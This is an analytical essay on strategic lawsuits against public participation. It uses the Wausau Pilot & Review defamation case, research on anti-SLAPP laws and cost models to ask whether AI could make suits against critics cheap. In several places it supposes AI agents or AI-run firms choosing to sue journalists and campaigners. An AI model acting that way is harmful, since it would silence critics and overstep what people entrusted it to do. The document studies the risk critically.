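# Automated litigation and the silencing of critics

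## Lawsuits used to silence critics, and why AI might make them cheaper

A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) punishes or stops criticism through the cost of defending against the suit, whatever its chance of winning. Plaintiffs have sued or threatened newspapers, campaigners, whistleblowers and customers who left bad reviews. Plaintiffs also have to pay, mostly for lawyers, which has put some limit on how many such suits they bring. Language models can now do part of the lawyers' work, so automated litigation, in which software chooses, drafts or submits legal claims with little human work on each one, might make it cheap to sue or threaten large numbers of critics.

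### A newspaper that won its case

The Wausau Pilot & Review is a small nonprofit news site in central Wisconsin. In August 2021 it reported that Cory Tomczyk, the owner of a local recycling business, had called a 13-year-old boy an anti-gay slur at a county meeting about a diversity resolution. Tomczyk denied it, and still does. He sued for defamation and lost, then lost again on appeal, but the case still nearly bankrupted the site. The expense built up at each stage of the case.

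A defamation dispute often begins with a letter. Tomczyk's letter demanded that the paper either produce evidence for the quotation or retract it, and the paper refused. The next step is the complaint, which opens a civil suit. It names the defendants, states the claims against them and asks the court for a remedy. *Brief of Defendants-Respondents* (Terry, Fuzesi and colleagues, 2023), the paper's filing on appeal, dates the complaint to 5 November 2021 and an amended version to June 2022. The amended version added the paper's founder and editor, Shereen Siewert, as an individual defendant. This put her savings at risk as well as the paper's, and she told Wisconsin Watch (2025) that she had talked to her son about selling him her home.

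A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a suit at the outset by arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every fact alleged in the complaint were true. A suit that gets past that point goes into discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. This is often the most expensive part of an American case. In the Wausau case, Tomczyk sat for a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) and admitted having used the slur on other occasions. Siewert had to hand over private text messages in which she had insulted him. The boy's mother and three other people at the meeting swore that they had heard the word, while a radio host who had sat beside Tomczyk swore that she had not heard it.

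The paper then moved for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide without a trial because no fact that matters is really in dispute. Judge Scott Corbett granted the motion on 28 April 2023. He ruled that Tomczyk had made himself a public figure in the debate over the resolution. American law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. Tomczyk could not prove that, so Corbett never had to decide whether Tomczyk had used the slur. On appeal, a panel of three judges reviewed the record afresh and reached the same result on 17 September 2024, in Stark's opinion in *Tomczyk v. Wausau Pilot and Review Corporation* (2024). Tomczyk complained afterwards that the courts had avoided the one question he wanted answered, and nearly three years of litigation had indeed left it unsettled.

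The paper had run up close to $150,000 in legal bills by the first dismissal, according to The New York Times' *Report on anti-gay slur could put Wisconsin news site out of business* (2023). Its entire annual budget was about $180,000, Siewert told Wisconsin Public Radio. Most of the legal bills came before that dismissal, whether the final total was $180,000, as Pulley (2025) reports in *Dem legislators reintroduce bill to protect free speech rights from frivolous lawsuits*, or nearly $200,000, as Wisconsin Public Radio reports in *State Senator’s Defamation Suit Against Wausau Publication Tossed by Appeals Court* (2024).

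Publicity saved the paper. After the Times story appeared, Williams & Connolly (2024), a large law firm, took on the appeal for free, and readers gave more than $140,000 online, according to The Badger Project's *GOP bill aiming to protect free speech rights from frivolous lawsuits advances* (2026). Siewert said some advertisers and many donors had backed away because a suit by a prominent Republican made a nonpartisan paper look liberal. A small paper without national coverage would have faced the legal bills and the loss of advertisers without this help.

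Wisconsin had no anti-SLAPP law, a statute that lets courts dismiss such suits early, and it still has none. A bill to create one died in the state Senate in March 2026. According to Wisconsin Examiner's *Why Republican ‘Anti-SLAPP’ Legislation Protecting Media Failed* (2026), Tomczyk, by then a senator, said he was the only one who spoke against it in his party's caucus but denied being the only reason it failed.

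### What counts as a SLAPP

Penelope Canan and George Pring, two academics at the University of Denver, introduced the term in 1988 after noticing that developers and companies were suing environmental campaigners for large sums. *Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation* (Canan and Pring, 1988) was part of this work. A companion paper, *Studying Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation* (Canan and Pring, 1988), gives the working definition, which requires a civil claim for money damages against people or groups outside government, over their advocacy to officials or voters on an issue of some public significance. The pair's hundred cases included parents sued for complaining to a school board about unsafe buses, and a grandmother sued over her campaign at city hall against video game parlours.

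All four conditions can be checked from the court papers, and none concerns the plaintiff's motive or the merits of the claim. The plaintiffs recast quarrels over matters such as zoning or school buses as private injuries, most often libel or interference with business, which a court would have to hear. Targets won about four-fifths of the cases that had reached a final judgment, after an average of 32 months; the Wausau case took 34.

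Read strictly, the 1988 definition of a SLAPP excludes the Wausau case, since a newspaper that reports on a meeting is not lobbying the county board. It also excludes suits against public officials, whom Canan and Pring set aside because officials have legal protections and resources of their own. Lawyers and campaigners now use the term more broadly, for suits over almost any speech on a public matter. *The SLAPP Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes a New York University database that includes cases against book publishers, activists and consumers who posted negative reviews. Legislatures have written their own tests into statute, some narrower and some broader.

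Many definitions add that the plaintiff must intend to silence critics, which is hard to show. Siewert thought the suit looked designed to crush her paper, Tomczyk said he wanted to clear his name, and neither court ruled on which of them was right. A definition based on the burden of defence avoids this problem, but every lawsuit burdens somebody, so the definition has to distinguish these suits from several things that resemble them.

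The most important of these is a well-founded defamation claim. Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, sued Fox over baseless claims that the company had conspired to influence the 2020 US presidential election. Fox settled just before trial for $787 million, a figure that Straight Arrow News' *This startup wants AI to police the media* repeats. Defending the case must have cost a great deal, but the pressure on Fox came from the likelihood of losing, which is how defamation law is supposed to work.

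The plaintiff in a nuisance suit seeks a settlement for less than it would cost to fight the case, so the defendant pays to end it. Similarly, almost all the defendants in the American record industry's mass suits against file-sharers in the 2000s settled because of the cost of a defence, whatever the merit of each claim. By contrast, someone who sues to silence a critic may not want money at all, and may be content for the case to drag on.

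Vexatious litigants are a different group, who sue repeatedly or flood their opponents with motions until a court makes them ask permission before filing anything more. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes a man who says he has been entitled since at least 2008 to single-character web addresses such as "a.com". A federal judge in California ordered him to pay more than $66,000 towards the other side's legal fees after he submitted duplicate motions and fake case citations that he had produced with AI. He appealed with a 456-page opening brief. This makes a lot of work for the companies he sues, but his grievance is over web addresses, not anything they have said about him.

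Finally, self-represented litigants (called "pro se" in the United States) go to court without a lawyer, often with a sincere but weak claim. TechSpot reports that a man named Sauve filed a handwritten complaint for $275,000, which failed within a month because the court had no jurisdiction. Three months later, with help from two chatbots, he returned with a neatly typed complaint and 50 further filings, and lost again. Others do better. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) reports that Amr Abouelmagd, who used ChatGPT to help write his motions in a child-custody case, obtained a favourable order from a Supreme Court justice in December 2025. Any remedy for automated SLAPPs that makes filing harder would make it harder for Abouelmagd too.

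### Who pays, and who else is watching

Under what lawyers call the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers whoever wins, unless a statute or a contract provides otherwise. That is why the Wausau paper could win twice and still owe the money. Under the English rule the loser ordinarily pays a large part of the winner's costs, an arrangement known as fee shifting. (English courts mostly suspend it for small claims, as a rule those up to £10,000.)

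The English rule protects critics who are sure of winning and can pay their lawyers until the case ends, but those who are unsure risk having to pay the plaintiff's legal bills as well as their own. The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA) points out that this risk may put a journalist's livelihood at stake, while the cost of launching a case is comparatively small for a rich claimant. It quotes one such claimant on a journalist he had sued: "I did it to make his life miserable, which I'm happy about." Even a critic who wins can recover only as much as the plaintiff owns, and a plaintiff with no assets can ignore an order to pay costs.

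Fear of legal costs can lead people to withhold lawful speech, which lawyers call a chilling effect. It can affect both the target of a lawsuit and others who are watching. In a 1983 judgment that Canan and Pring quote, the US Supreme Court called a lawsuit "a powerful instrument of coercion or retaliation" and noted that a defendant will probably have to hire a lawyer however weak the claim. The Wausau case fits this idea only in part, because the paper lost coverage to expense rather than fear. It stood by its story, refused to retract it and kept publishing. But it had been about to hire another reporter to cover the smaller towns nearby, and it put the hiring on hold because the money had gone to lawyers.

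### What software can do in a lawsuit

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a filing service. An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make most of the everyday decisions, including whether to sue. Whether software could itself be the plaintiff is a separate legal question, and the argument here requires only that it does the work.

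That work begins with finding someone to sue. *Double Check for Defamation* describes a program from CaliberAI, an Irish company, that scans text for assertions that a person or group did something illegal or immoral, and assesses whether they meet the legal definition of defamation. Its makers intended it for publishers who want to catch such assertions before publication, but they told Silicon Republic that law firms and public relations companies were also very interested. Running the same scan on what other people have already published about a client would produce a list of possible defendants.

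AI is further along at drafting. Garfield AI, a law firm authorised by the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales, uses software for most of the work of recovering business debts of up to £10,000. In June 2026 it won its first trial, for a freelancer with an unpaid bill. The freelancer used the software to generate the letters before action, prepare and issue the claim, and contest a counterclaim. The firm instructed a human barrister shortly before the trial, who argued the case in a three-hour hearing, and the court awarded about £7,000, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court* reports that the firm has handled more than 600 claims, most of which settled before any ruling.

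Filing a claim needs only a little human help. In May 2026 JustClaim (2026) opened its service for court claims in England and Wales to AI agents. A user describes a debt to a chatbot, which gathers the missing facts and sets up the claim. The user then has to read the claim, sign a statement that it is true and enter a payment card before JustClaim prints the form and posts it to the court. The company says it will not build a way round those steps, because a false statement of truth can put the signatory in contempt of court. Law and company policy therefore limit the automation more than the technology does.

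Lawyers may notice the change most in how quickly opponents reply. Minh Vu, a partner at the American firm Seyfarth Shaw who defends businesses against disability claims, told Strom that opponents who used AI were answering her firm's filings within an hour.

None of these examples is a SLAPP. Garfield AI and JustClaim handle debts and similar money claims, not libel, and the people who answered Vu so quickly were suing businesses over disability access. But most of what Tomczyk's side had to produce was also text: a demand letter, two versions of a complaint, a response to the motion for summary judgment, and an appeal brief. Tomczyk had to sit for the deposition himself, though, and he made his most awkward admission there.

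### The argument in five premises

Five claims underlie the worry that AI agents, or firms run largely by AI, could use the courts to silence journalists, researchers, campaigners and regulators.

1. Such suits silence people even when they fail.
2. AI lowers the cost of suing by more than it lowers the cost of defending.
3. AI is already adding to court filings.
4. There are plaintiffs who would use AI against critics, and who could.
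5. Present safeguards fail at high volume.

The second premise has to compare AI's effect on the plaintiff's costs with its effect on the target's, because the total burden on critics depends on the ratio between them. Suppose that a plaintiff has a budget *B*, and that each suit costs the plaintiff *p* and the target *d*. The budget pays for *B*/*p* suits, which cost critics a total of *B* × *d*/*p*. If AI halves both *p* and *d*, the plaintiff can sue twice as many people, but each pays half as much, so the total stays the same. If AI halves *p* alone, the total doubles. The formula doesn't show whether ten critics with bills of $15,000 each would fall silent as readily as one with a bill of $150,000, which is a matter for the first premise.

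The third and fourth premises are separate because filings could rise steeply without any being aimed at a critic. Debt collectors and people like Sauve would be enough to raise the count. On the fifth premise, a court that could recognise and dismiss a bad suit before the target had spent much would keep *d* small, however low *p* fell. But the usual safeguards start to work only after somebody has read and answered the complaint, and somebody has to do that for every suit.

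## Do such lawsuits silence people?

When a lawsuit silences a critic completely, researchers have very little to count. An editor who drops a story after a lawyer's letter publishes no article and usually has no reason to publicise the letter. Court files survive, but a suit over published criticism starts after publication, so the files mostly record people whom the fear of a suit did not stop. Researchers testing the first premise therefore have to use indirect evidence.

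### Silence without a lawsuit

The threat of a lawsuit can silence critics even if nobody sues. *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws* (Schaufele, 2022) models this as a game between a property developer and a conservation group. The group first decides whether to protest against a building project. If it protests, the developer decides whether to sue for defamation.

Write *V* for the value of the project to the developer and *W* for the value to the group of stopping it, and keep *p* and *d* for what a suit costs the plaintiff and the target. The project goes ahead with probability γ if the developer leaves the protesters alone, and with a higher probability β if the developer sues. Leaving aside any damages, suing pays when

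(β − γ)*V* > *p*

and a group that expects a suit will protest only if

(1 − β)*W* > *d*.

Suppose the project is worth $1 million to the developer and a suit raises its chance of going ahead from 50% to 70%. The developer would then spend up to $200,000 on suing. If the group values stopping the project at $100,000, a protest that draws a suit has a 30% chance of success and is worth $30,000 to the group. Defending the suit would cost $50,000, so the group does not protest. The developer then files nothing, and neither the court nor the local paper has a record of a dispute.

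A fall in *p* makes more threats believable, while a fall in *d* makes more critics willing to fight. The model also helps compare the effect of ten $15,000 bills with that of one $150,000 bill. Facing a bill of $15,000, determined critics such as the conservation group in the example would protest after all, but casual ones, such as someone who only wanted to post a bad review of a clinic, would probably still stay silent. However, the model assumes that both sides have full knowledge of the odds, which few real critics have, and a frightened person may well overestimate the bill.

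### What the counts measure

Neither the UK nor Europe has official statistics on SLAPPs, according to Coe's *Lawsuits Against Public Participation and the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, but campaigners have compiled their own. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), an alliance of campaigning groups, documented 1,303 suits in 43 countries from 2010 to the end of 2024, including 167 filed in 2024, according to the *2025 Report*, a summary by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS. Corruption was the most common subject, at 36.1% of cases, followed by the environment at 16.3%, according to 2023 data cited in Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025*. CASE figures cited by the Council of Europe show that business interests brought 42.5% of the suits from 2010 to 2023 and politicians 35.5%.

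CASE uses a method that the Amsterdam Law Clinics devised and relies on its member organisations and national experts to report lawsuits in their countries, according to its *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe* (2024). Its count therefore depends on how hard these contributors look. CASE recorded 27 suits for 2016 and 85 for 2017, according to Agence Europe's *Number of SLAPPs against journalists continues to rise in Europe* (2024), but it seems unlikely that the number filed tripled in a single year. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the total rose by 254, of which 167 were suits from 2024 and 87 were older suits that CASE had only just found.

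Some national figures suggest that CASE misses many suits. The Croatian Journalists' Association reports at least 696 active suits against journalists and media outlets in Croatia alone, more than half of CASE's total for the continent over fifteen years. The claims total about €3.1 million, or roughly €4,500 each. But many of these suits may be ordinary defamation claims, and CASE's list has the same problem. Wragg, in *SLAPPs in England and Wales*, reviewed the cases behind CASE's earlier figures, which the British government had relied on, and called the figures "seriously inaccurate" because some of the claims were not SLAPPs on any analysis.

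The American count has a different gap. Columbia Journalism Review reports that New York University's database lists 500 cases for 2024, 69 of which involved the media. According to *When Speaking Freely Pays* (Guernsey, Serfling and Yan, 2025), the database finds cases through court citations to anti-SLAPP statutes. That method will tend to miss suits in states without such a statute, such as the Wausau case.

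Better counts would still not settle the first premise. They would show how many critics had to defend themselves, but not how many of them then went quiet or how many others never spoke. CASE itself thinks that most of the silencing happens before any suit, through threatening letters. That may well be right, but a database of lawsuits cannot confirm it.

### Asking the people who were sued

Canan and Pring tried to find out whether targets went quiet. For their 1988 study, they coded the court papers of 100 suits against 772 defendants. The plaintiffs demanded between $10,000 and $100 million, with an average of $7.4 million, which would frighten most people who had spoken at a zoning hearing. Canan and Pring found the suits by sampling the records of six trial courts, writing to 975 public interest groups, searching legal databases and publicising their project. The suits lasted 32 months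 on average, but those found through the legal databases lasted almost two years longer than the others, so the average partly reflects how the suits were found.

Court papers do not record what defendants did next, so Canan and Pring also talked to some of them. The pair had expected the defendants to have withdrawn from politics, and many had. Others had become more active, recruiting new members to their organisations, going to law school or winning local office. Canan and Pring concluded that such lawsuits do not always have a chilling effect.

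Canan and Pring then set out to measure whether the suits silence people. The archive entry for their data, *Strategic Lawsuits Against Public Participation (SLAPPs), 1987-1990* (Canan and Pring, 2005), lists four groups of respondents: 104 targets, 50 plaintiffs, 56 people who had spoken out in the same disputes without being sued, and 58 politically active people who had never heard of such suits. Canan and Pring asked them whether they would take part in imaginary political conflicts. In their 1996 book, they wrote that the answers "prove scientifically for the first time" that the suits typically chill their victims. They also reported that people with no knowledge of SLAPPs were significantly less cautious.

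The book printed no statistics from the survey to support this, as Milner (1997) complained in a review, *Decentering the First Amendment*. The survey's design also had weaknesses, since it used a convenience sample (people the researchers could readily reach) and asked about hypothetical conflicts. Worse, the 58 people who had never heard of SLAPPs were in the study because targets had named them as very active in their communities. They would probably sound keener on politics than the average target even without any lawsuits.

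Milner also thought that Pring and Canan doubted their witnesses selectively. In one rezoning dispute, everybody they interviewed on both sides said they would do it again. Pring and Canan called this atypical and suggested that the targets might be overstating their future courage, but they didn't raise similar doubts about people who said they had been scared off.

A more recent survey, Foreign Policy Centre's *Unsafe for Scrutiny* (2020), drew on 63 investigative reporters in 41 countries who worked on financial crime and corruption. ICIJ, a journalists' network that supported the survey, summarised it in *Threats, violence, trolling, and frivolous lawsuits used to silence journalists* (2020), which described frivolous legal threats as a key means of intimidating such reporters. But the survey sought out journalists who had already been targeted, and it covered violence and online abuse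 as well as legal threats. A reporter who fears both violence and a libel suit may drop a story because of the violence.

*Safety and Work-related Risks*, a survey by the Worlds of Journalism Study, found that self-censorship is among the most common ways journalists in many countries protect themselves, but that the threats they face are mainly psychological and digital. In Albania, for example, 8.5% of journalists reported legal action over their work, while 56.4% reported surveillance and 61.5% reported demeaning or hateful speech. So lawsuits could account for only part of the self-censorship there, although fear of a suit may also silence reporters who have never been sued.

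Self-censorship is also a loose term that covers both a reporter who softened an adjective and one who abandoned a year's work. These surveys make it likely that legal threats silence some journalists, but they give no usable estimate of how much criticism the public has missed as a result.

### What happens when a state protects critics

Anti-SLAPP laws, which reduce the threat of such lawsuits, offer another way to test whether the suits silence people. California passed the first in 1992, others followed at different times, and by 2026, 40 American states and the District of Columbia had passed them. If the threat of a suit was discouraging criticism of companies, criticism should increase once a state passes a law, and companies might behave differently as a result.

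Researchers test this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose firms in a state with a new law cut their pollution from 100 tonnes to 80, while similar firms elsewhere cut theirs from 100 to 90 over the same years. Researchers subtract the second fall from the first and attribute the remaining 10 tonnes to the law. This removes the influence of anything that affected both groups, such as a recession, but not of anything else that happened only in the adopting states at about the same time. Researchers therefore check that the two groups followed parallel trends before the law, and assume they would have continued to do so without it. They also have to avoid using states that adopted early as the comparison for states that adopted late, a mistake that can even give the estimated effect the wrong sign.

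The most relevant of these studies look at speech. Chen, Li and Li (2025), in *Freedom of Expression and Stock Price Crash Risk*, found that after a state passed a law, the media became more negative and firms headquartered there became less prone to sudden falls in their share price. They attribute this to managers finding it harder to hold back bad news until it all comes out at once. Guernsey and colleagues add that the more negative tone appeared in newspapers, in employees' reviews on Glassdoor and in investors' commentary on Seeking Alpha. They also describe related results from three other studies. Chemmanur, Rajaiya and Sheng found more Glassdoor reviews and lower ratings, and Böke and colleagues found more mentions of fraud, discrimination and safety. Lee and colleagues found fewer and shorter SLAPPs, and wider coverage of firms that had suffered an adverse event.

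In *Silencing Pollution*, Chen, Ke and Kuang (2026) measured what companies did. They matched the US government's register of toxic releases to 1,600 listed firms from 1990 to 2019. For each year in which some state passed a law, they compared firms in that state with firms in states that still had no law five years later, using data from five years before to five years after. Combining these comparisons gave 118,287 observations, because the same firm can serve as a comparison several times. They estimate that toxic releases fell by roughly 41% (a coefficient of −0.5308 on the logarithm of releases), or about 18% relative to sales. Environmental news about the firms increased and became more negative.

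*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared workplaces of the same company in different states. Injuries fell significantly at sites in states that had passed a law, relative to the company's other sites. Comparing sites within the same company rules out many explanations based on management or industry.

Guernsey and colleagues studied the cost of equity, the return that investors require for holding a company's shares, using 51,455 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) from 1987 to 2023. They inferred this return from share prices and analysts' earnings forecasts, and found that it fell by 0.455 percentage points after a state passed a law, or about 7% of the 6.6% average. They think investors demanded less, even though companies faced louder criticism, because investors no longer had to guess at what a company was hiding.

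### How far the inference holds

These results fit the idea that fear of lawsuits had been keeping people quiet, but some of them are suspiciously large. In the pollution study, average toxic releases per firm fell by about a third over thirty years, from 1.13 million pounds in 1990 to 750,000 in 2019. It is odd that a change in the rules for defamation suits should cut releases by 41%, more than the whole drop over three decades of regulation and new technology. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the 41% was calculated with logarithms, which give a small polluter as much weight as a large one. Even so, it looks too high to take at face value.

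Most of the studies also assign each company to the state where it has its headquarters. But a company based in Texas may sue a critic in Wisconsin, where the Texas law may not apply, and federal courts differ over whether to apply these state laws at all. Guernsey and colleagues reply that such errors should blur the comparison and push the estimate towards zero. This is a fair defence of a modest result, but it makes the pollution study's result harder to believe, because the true effect would then have to exceed 41%. The injury study largely avoids the problem because it uses the location of each workplace.

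California's law protects speech on almost any public matter, while those of Delaware and Nebraska apply in much narrower settings. The main analyses treat all the laws alike, but the studies of pollution, injuries and the cost of equity also tested whether stronger laws had larger effects, and all found that they did. A coincidence of timing would be less likely to produce that pattern.

The method's popularity creates another problem. Many teams have now tested the same few dozen legal changes against crash risk, innovation, injuries, employee reviews and many other outcomes, and with so many tests, some will show an effect by chance. Economists usually accept a result when the estimate is at least about two standard errors from zero. To account for testing 20 outcomes, Chen and colleagues used a threshold of about 3.0 in the manuscript of the pollution study, and their two main estimates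 were 4.03 and 3.25 standard errors from zero. However, all 20 outcomes were measures of pollution, and the threshold would be higher if it also accounted for the outcomes other teams have tested.

Griffin, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Free Speech, the Right to Petition, and Corporate Innovation*, found that companies innovated more successfully after their states passed anti-SLAPP laws. They concluded that their results did not support the view that firms use SLAPPs to stifle information "contrary to their interests", such as trade secrets. If companies had been using these lawsuits to keep valuable secrets from leaking, weakening the lawsuits should have hurt innovation.

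That argument is reasonable for trade secrets but weaker for criticism, because Griffin and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a narrower gap between what firms and outside investors know. If investors learned more once the laws passed, something had been keeping the information from them, and fear of a lawsuit is an obvious candidate. Still, the same rise in innovation would fit either account. Studies that infer changes in speech from their supposed consequences generally have this weakness, so those that measured reviews and news coverage directly deserve more weight.

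Schaufele compared 35 Canadian municipalities in provinces with and without anti-SLAPP laws and found that the laws reduced construction investment by $60 million or $80 million a month (his paper gives both figures). Builders also started 120 fewer single-family homes a month, partly offset by more apartments. He presents this as a drawback of the laws, and it may be one for people who need houses. But it is also what the model would predict if developers had been using the threat of a suit to keep opponents away from planning meetings. However, developers were involved in only five of the 52 anti-SLAPP motions that Ontario's courts considered between 2016 and 2021, which seem too few to explain such a large drop. Either most of the effect came from threats that never reached a court, or the estimate reflects something else that happened in the three provinces with such laws.

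On balance, the American studies support a limited version of the claim that such lawsuits silence people. People say more unflattering things about listed companies once a state makes it safer to do so, which implies that some of them had been holding back. The estimates of the size of this effect are less reliable. The results also don't carry over easily to a local newspaper or a residents' group, whose opponents are often builders or police officers and seldom listed companies.

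### Suits that backfired, and who gives in

Milner's review describes cases from Pring and Canan's own book in which the lawsuit did not silence the target. A furniture shop sued a woman who had complained publicly about a late delivery, and the experience "launched" her as a consumer activist. A dairy sued a campaigner against raw milk, who became more careful about what he said but kept speaking out. Opponents of the Two Forks Dam in Colorado lost to a plaintiff in court, but years later much the same coalition persuaded the federal government to veto the project.

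In another of these cases, a property company sued a woman who had shown that it owed back taxes on its lots in her subdivision. She lost her house, and her marriage suffered. The state later passed a law to protect whistleblowers because of her case. She eventually returned to public life, so a survey taken then would have counted her as undeterred, but she said she had "missed an awful lot of years".

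Publicity can also make a suit backfire, as the donations to the Wausau paper showed. Index on Censorship reports that Signature Clinic, a British cosmetic surgery firm, received a mock award for abusive litigants, "Farcical Threat of the Year". The firm had threatened former patients with prison over their negative reviews. A court dismissed one of its claims in 2024 as "totally without merit", and the firm has lost or settled most of the others. The award presumably made the complaints known to people who would never have read the reviews. But a settlement can include a promise to take down a review, which silences the patient who makes it.

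Journalists seem to believe that exposure deters attackers. Rappler (2026), a Philippine news site, describes a survey by the non-profit Forbidden Stories of 204 journalists in 53 countries who had faced attacks over their work. Asked what their attackers feared most, 68% chose global journalistic investigations and 17% chose legal action. These are the victims' guesses about their attackers, and the attacks include violence as well as lawsuits. Suits that backfire are also much easier to find than suits that work, because only the backfires become news. The known examples therefore show that a SLAPP can fail to silence its target, but not how often this happens.

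Access to a lawyer seems to matter a good deal in whether targets hold out. Milner noticed that the targets in the book who fought back often had one at little or no cost. A well-off Washington neighbourhood group got the large firm Arnold & Porter to countersue for it, and a consumer group got Kirkland & Ellis. Liability insurance sometimes pays for a defence too, although insurers also press their clients to settle. Media Defence's *Journalist Impact Survey* (2026) had only 23 responses, all from cases the charity had supported, so it cannot show what happens to journalists in general. But one Nigerian journalist told Media Defence that without that support there would have been no lawyer and "the consequences would have been fatal".

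Having money does not guarantee that a defendant will resist. ABC News and CBS News paid a total of $32 million to settle claims by President Trump, Sugars (2025) reports in *Journalists are facing attacks, both digital and physical*, while the much smaller Des Moines Register was still fighting him in July 2025. A large company has other business to protect and may find it cheaper to pay. A campaigner with a single cause may not find giving up worthwhile at any price, which in Schaufele's terms is a very high *W*.

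The people most likely to give in are therefore those with a modest stake in what they said and nobody to defend them, such as a dissatisfied patient or a resident who spoke once at a planning meeting. They are also the least likely to attract a free lawyer or a national newspaper reporter. A plaintiff who sued a hundred of them at once might make headlines, but few would get the kind of help that saved the Wausau paper.

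## What a lawsuit costs each side, and what AI changes

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) shows how a plaintiff can make money from a lawsuit with almost no chance of winning, as long as the suit costs more to answer than to file. Suits meant to silence critics rely on the same gap between the two sides' costs. According to the second premise, AI widens that gap.

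### How a hopeless suit can pay

In Rosenberg and Shavell's main example, the plaintiff pays $25 to file a claim and would pay another $100 to take it to trial, where he has a 1% chance of winning $1,000. That chance is worth $10, so he would never go to trial, and the defendant knows it. But the defendant still has to spend $200 answering the claim, because otherwise the plaintiff normally wins by default. If the plaintiff offers to drop the case for $180, paying is cheaper for the defendant. The plaintiff may not even need to file, since a letter that credibly threatens a suit can get nearly as much.

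Courts do little to check unanswered claims, at least in debt cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants in Los Angeles respond to only 6% of debt collection suits. Court lawyers there spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment. The researchers audited 188 cases with default judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any default judgment.

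Thompson (2024) applied the nuisance-suit model to AI in *AI and the law*. He noted that AI lowers the cost of defending as well as filing, so the number of frivolous suits may rise or fall, depending on which cost falls faster. The comparison has to be in dollars, not percentages. In the example, the plaintiff can make up to $175, which is the $200 defence cost minus the $25 filing cost. If AI halves both costs, he can make only $87.50. If AI makes filing free and leaves the defence cost unchanged, he gains just $25. This kind of plaintiff profits because defence is expensive, so he stands to lose more from cheaper defence than he can gain from cheaper filing.

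Rosenberg and Shavell also found that nuisance suits would never occur under the English rule, because the defendant could fight the suit and recover the legal costs from the plaintiff. That result depends on a defendant who is sure of winning and a plaintiff who can pay. AI may also weaken the rule's deterrent effect a little. As Thompson notes, a plaintiff who expects to lose under that rule expects to pay both sides' costs and nothing else, so losing becomes less expensive if AI lowers those costs.

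### When the plaintiff wants silence

In these models, the plaintiff drops a frivolous case as soon as the defendant fights it. A plaintiff who wants to silence a critic has less reason to drop the case, since each further stage adds to the critic's legal costs.

Let *V* now be the value to the plaintiff of one critic's silence, and *q* the chance that a suit will achieve it. As before, *p* is what the suit costs the plaintiff. Let *F* be the penalties the plaintiff can expect, such as fines or an order to pay the other side's costs, weighted by how likely they are. The suit pays when

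*qV* > *p* + *F*

The target compares the cost of defending, *d*, with *W*, the value of continuing to speak. If the target can recover a share *r* of the defence cost from the plaintiff, which anti-SLAPP laws can increase, the target gives in when

(1 − *r*)*d* > *W*

The second condition feeds into the first, because the plaintiff's chance of success depends on how many critics would rather give in than pay.

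In this example, which uses invented figures, a regional property company has twenty critics, including residents, bloggers and a local paper. Silencing one critic is worth $40,000 to the company. The most that each critic would pay to keep speaking ranges evenly from nothing to $100,000, and critics recover none of their legal costs. A defence bill of $50,000 therefore silences half of them, and one of $20,000 silences a fifth.

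| | Before AI | AI helps the plaintiff | AI helps both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of suing, *p* | $30,000 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Expected penalties, *F* | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost of defending, *d* | $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of silence, *q* | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Expected gain, *qV* | $20,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Net result of one suit | −$13,000 | +$10,000 | −$2,000 |
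| Net result of twenty suits | −$260,000 | +$200,000 | −$40,000 |

Before AI, the company leaves its critics alone because it would lose money on each suit. Once AI has cut the company's own costs, it does best to sue all twenty critics. Its legal bill is $140,000, down from the $600,000 the same suits would have cost before AI. About ten critics give in, and the other ten spend a total of $500,000. A judge who noticed twenty similar complaints might be harsher, but the company would still come out ahead even if the expected penalty tripled to $9,000 a suit.

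In the last column, AI has cut the cost of suing by 77% and the cost of defending by 60%. The second premise is therefore true, but the suits still do not pay. For them to pay, AI has to favour the plaintiff by a large enough margin, which depends on how much the critic's silence is worth to the plaintiff.

The cost of suing hardly matters to a very rich plaintiff. If a critic's silence is worth $1 million to the plaintiff, one suit is worth $467,000 before AI and $490,000 after it, so the plaintiff would sue either way. Cheaper defence makes much more difference. When only a fifth of critics give in, the value of the suit drops to $190,000, although suing is still profitable.

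The new plaintiffs are those with less at stake. If half of critics give in, a suit before AI was worth bringing only when silencing the critic was worth more than $66,000 to the plaintiff. After AI, the threshold is $20,000. Silencing a few bad reviews might be worth an amount between those figures to a clinic. The same might be true of a billionaire's minor critics, since even the rich have had little reason to spend $30,000 on someone few people read.

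### Why a threat to carry on becomes believable

The targets in this example expect to pay the whole $50,000. If they thought the company would drop the suit after the first exchange of papers, they might expect to pay $12,000. Only 12% would then give in, and the company would lose money on the suits even with AI. The company therefore has to convince its targets that it will keep litigating.

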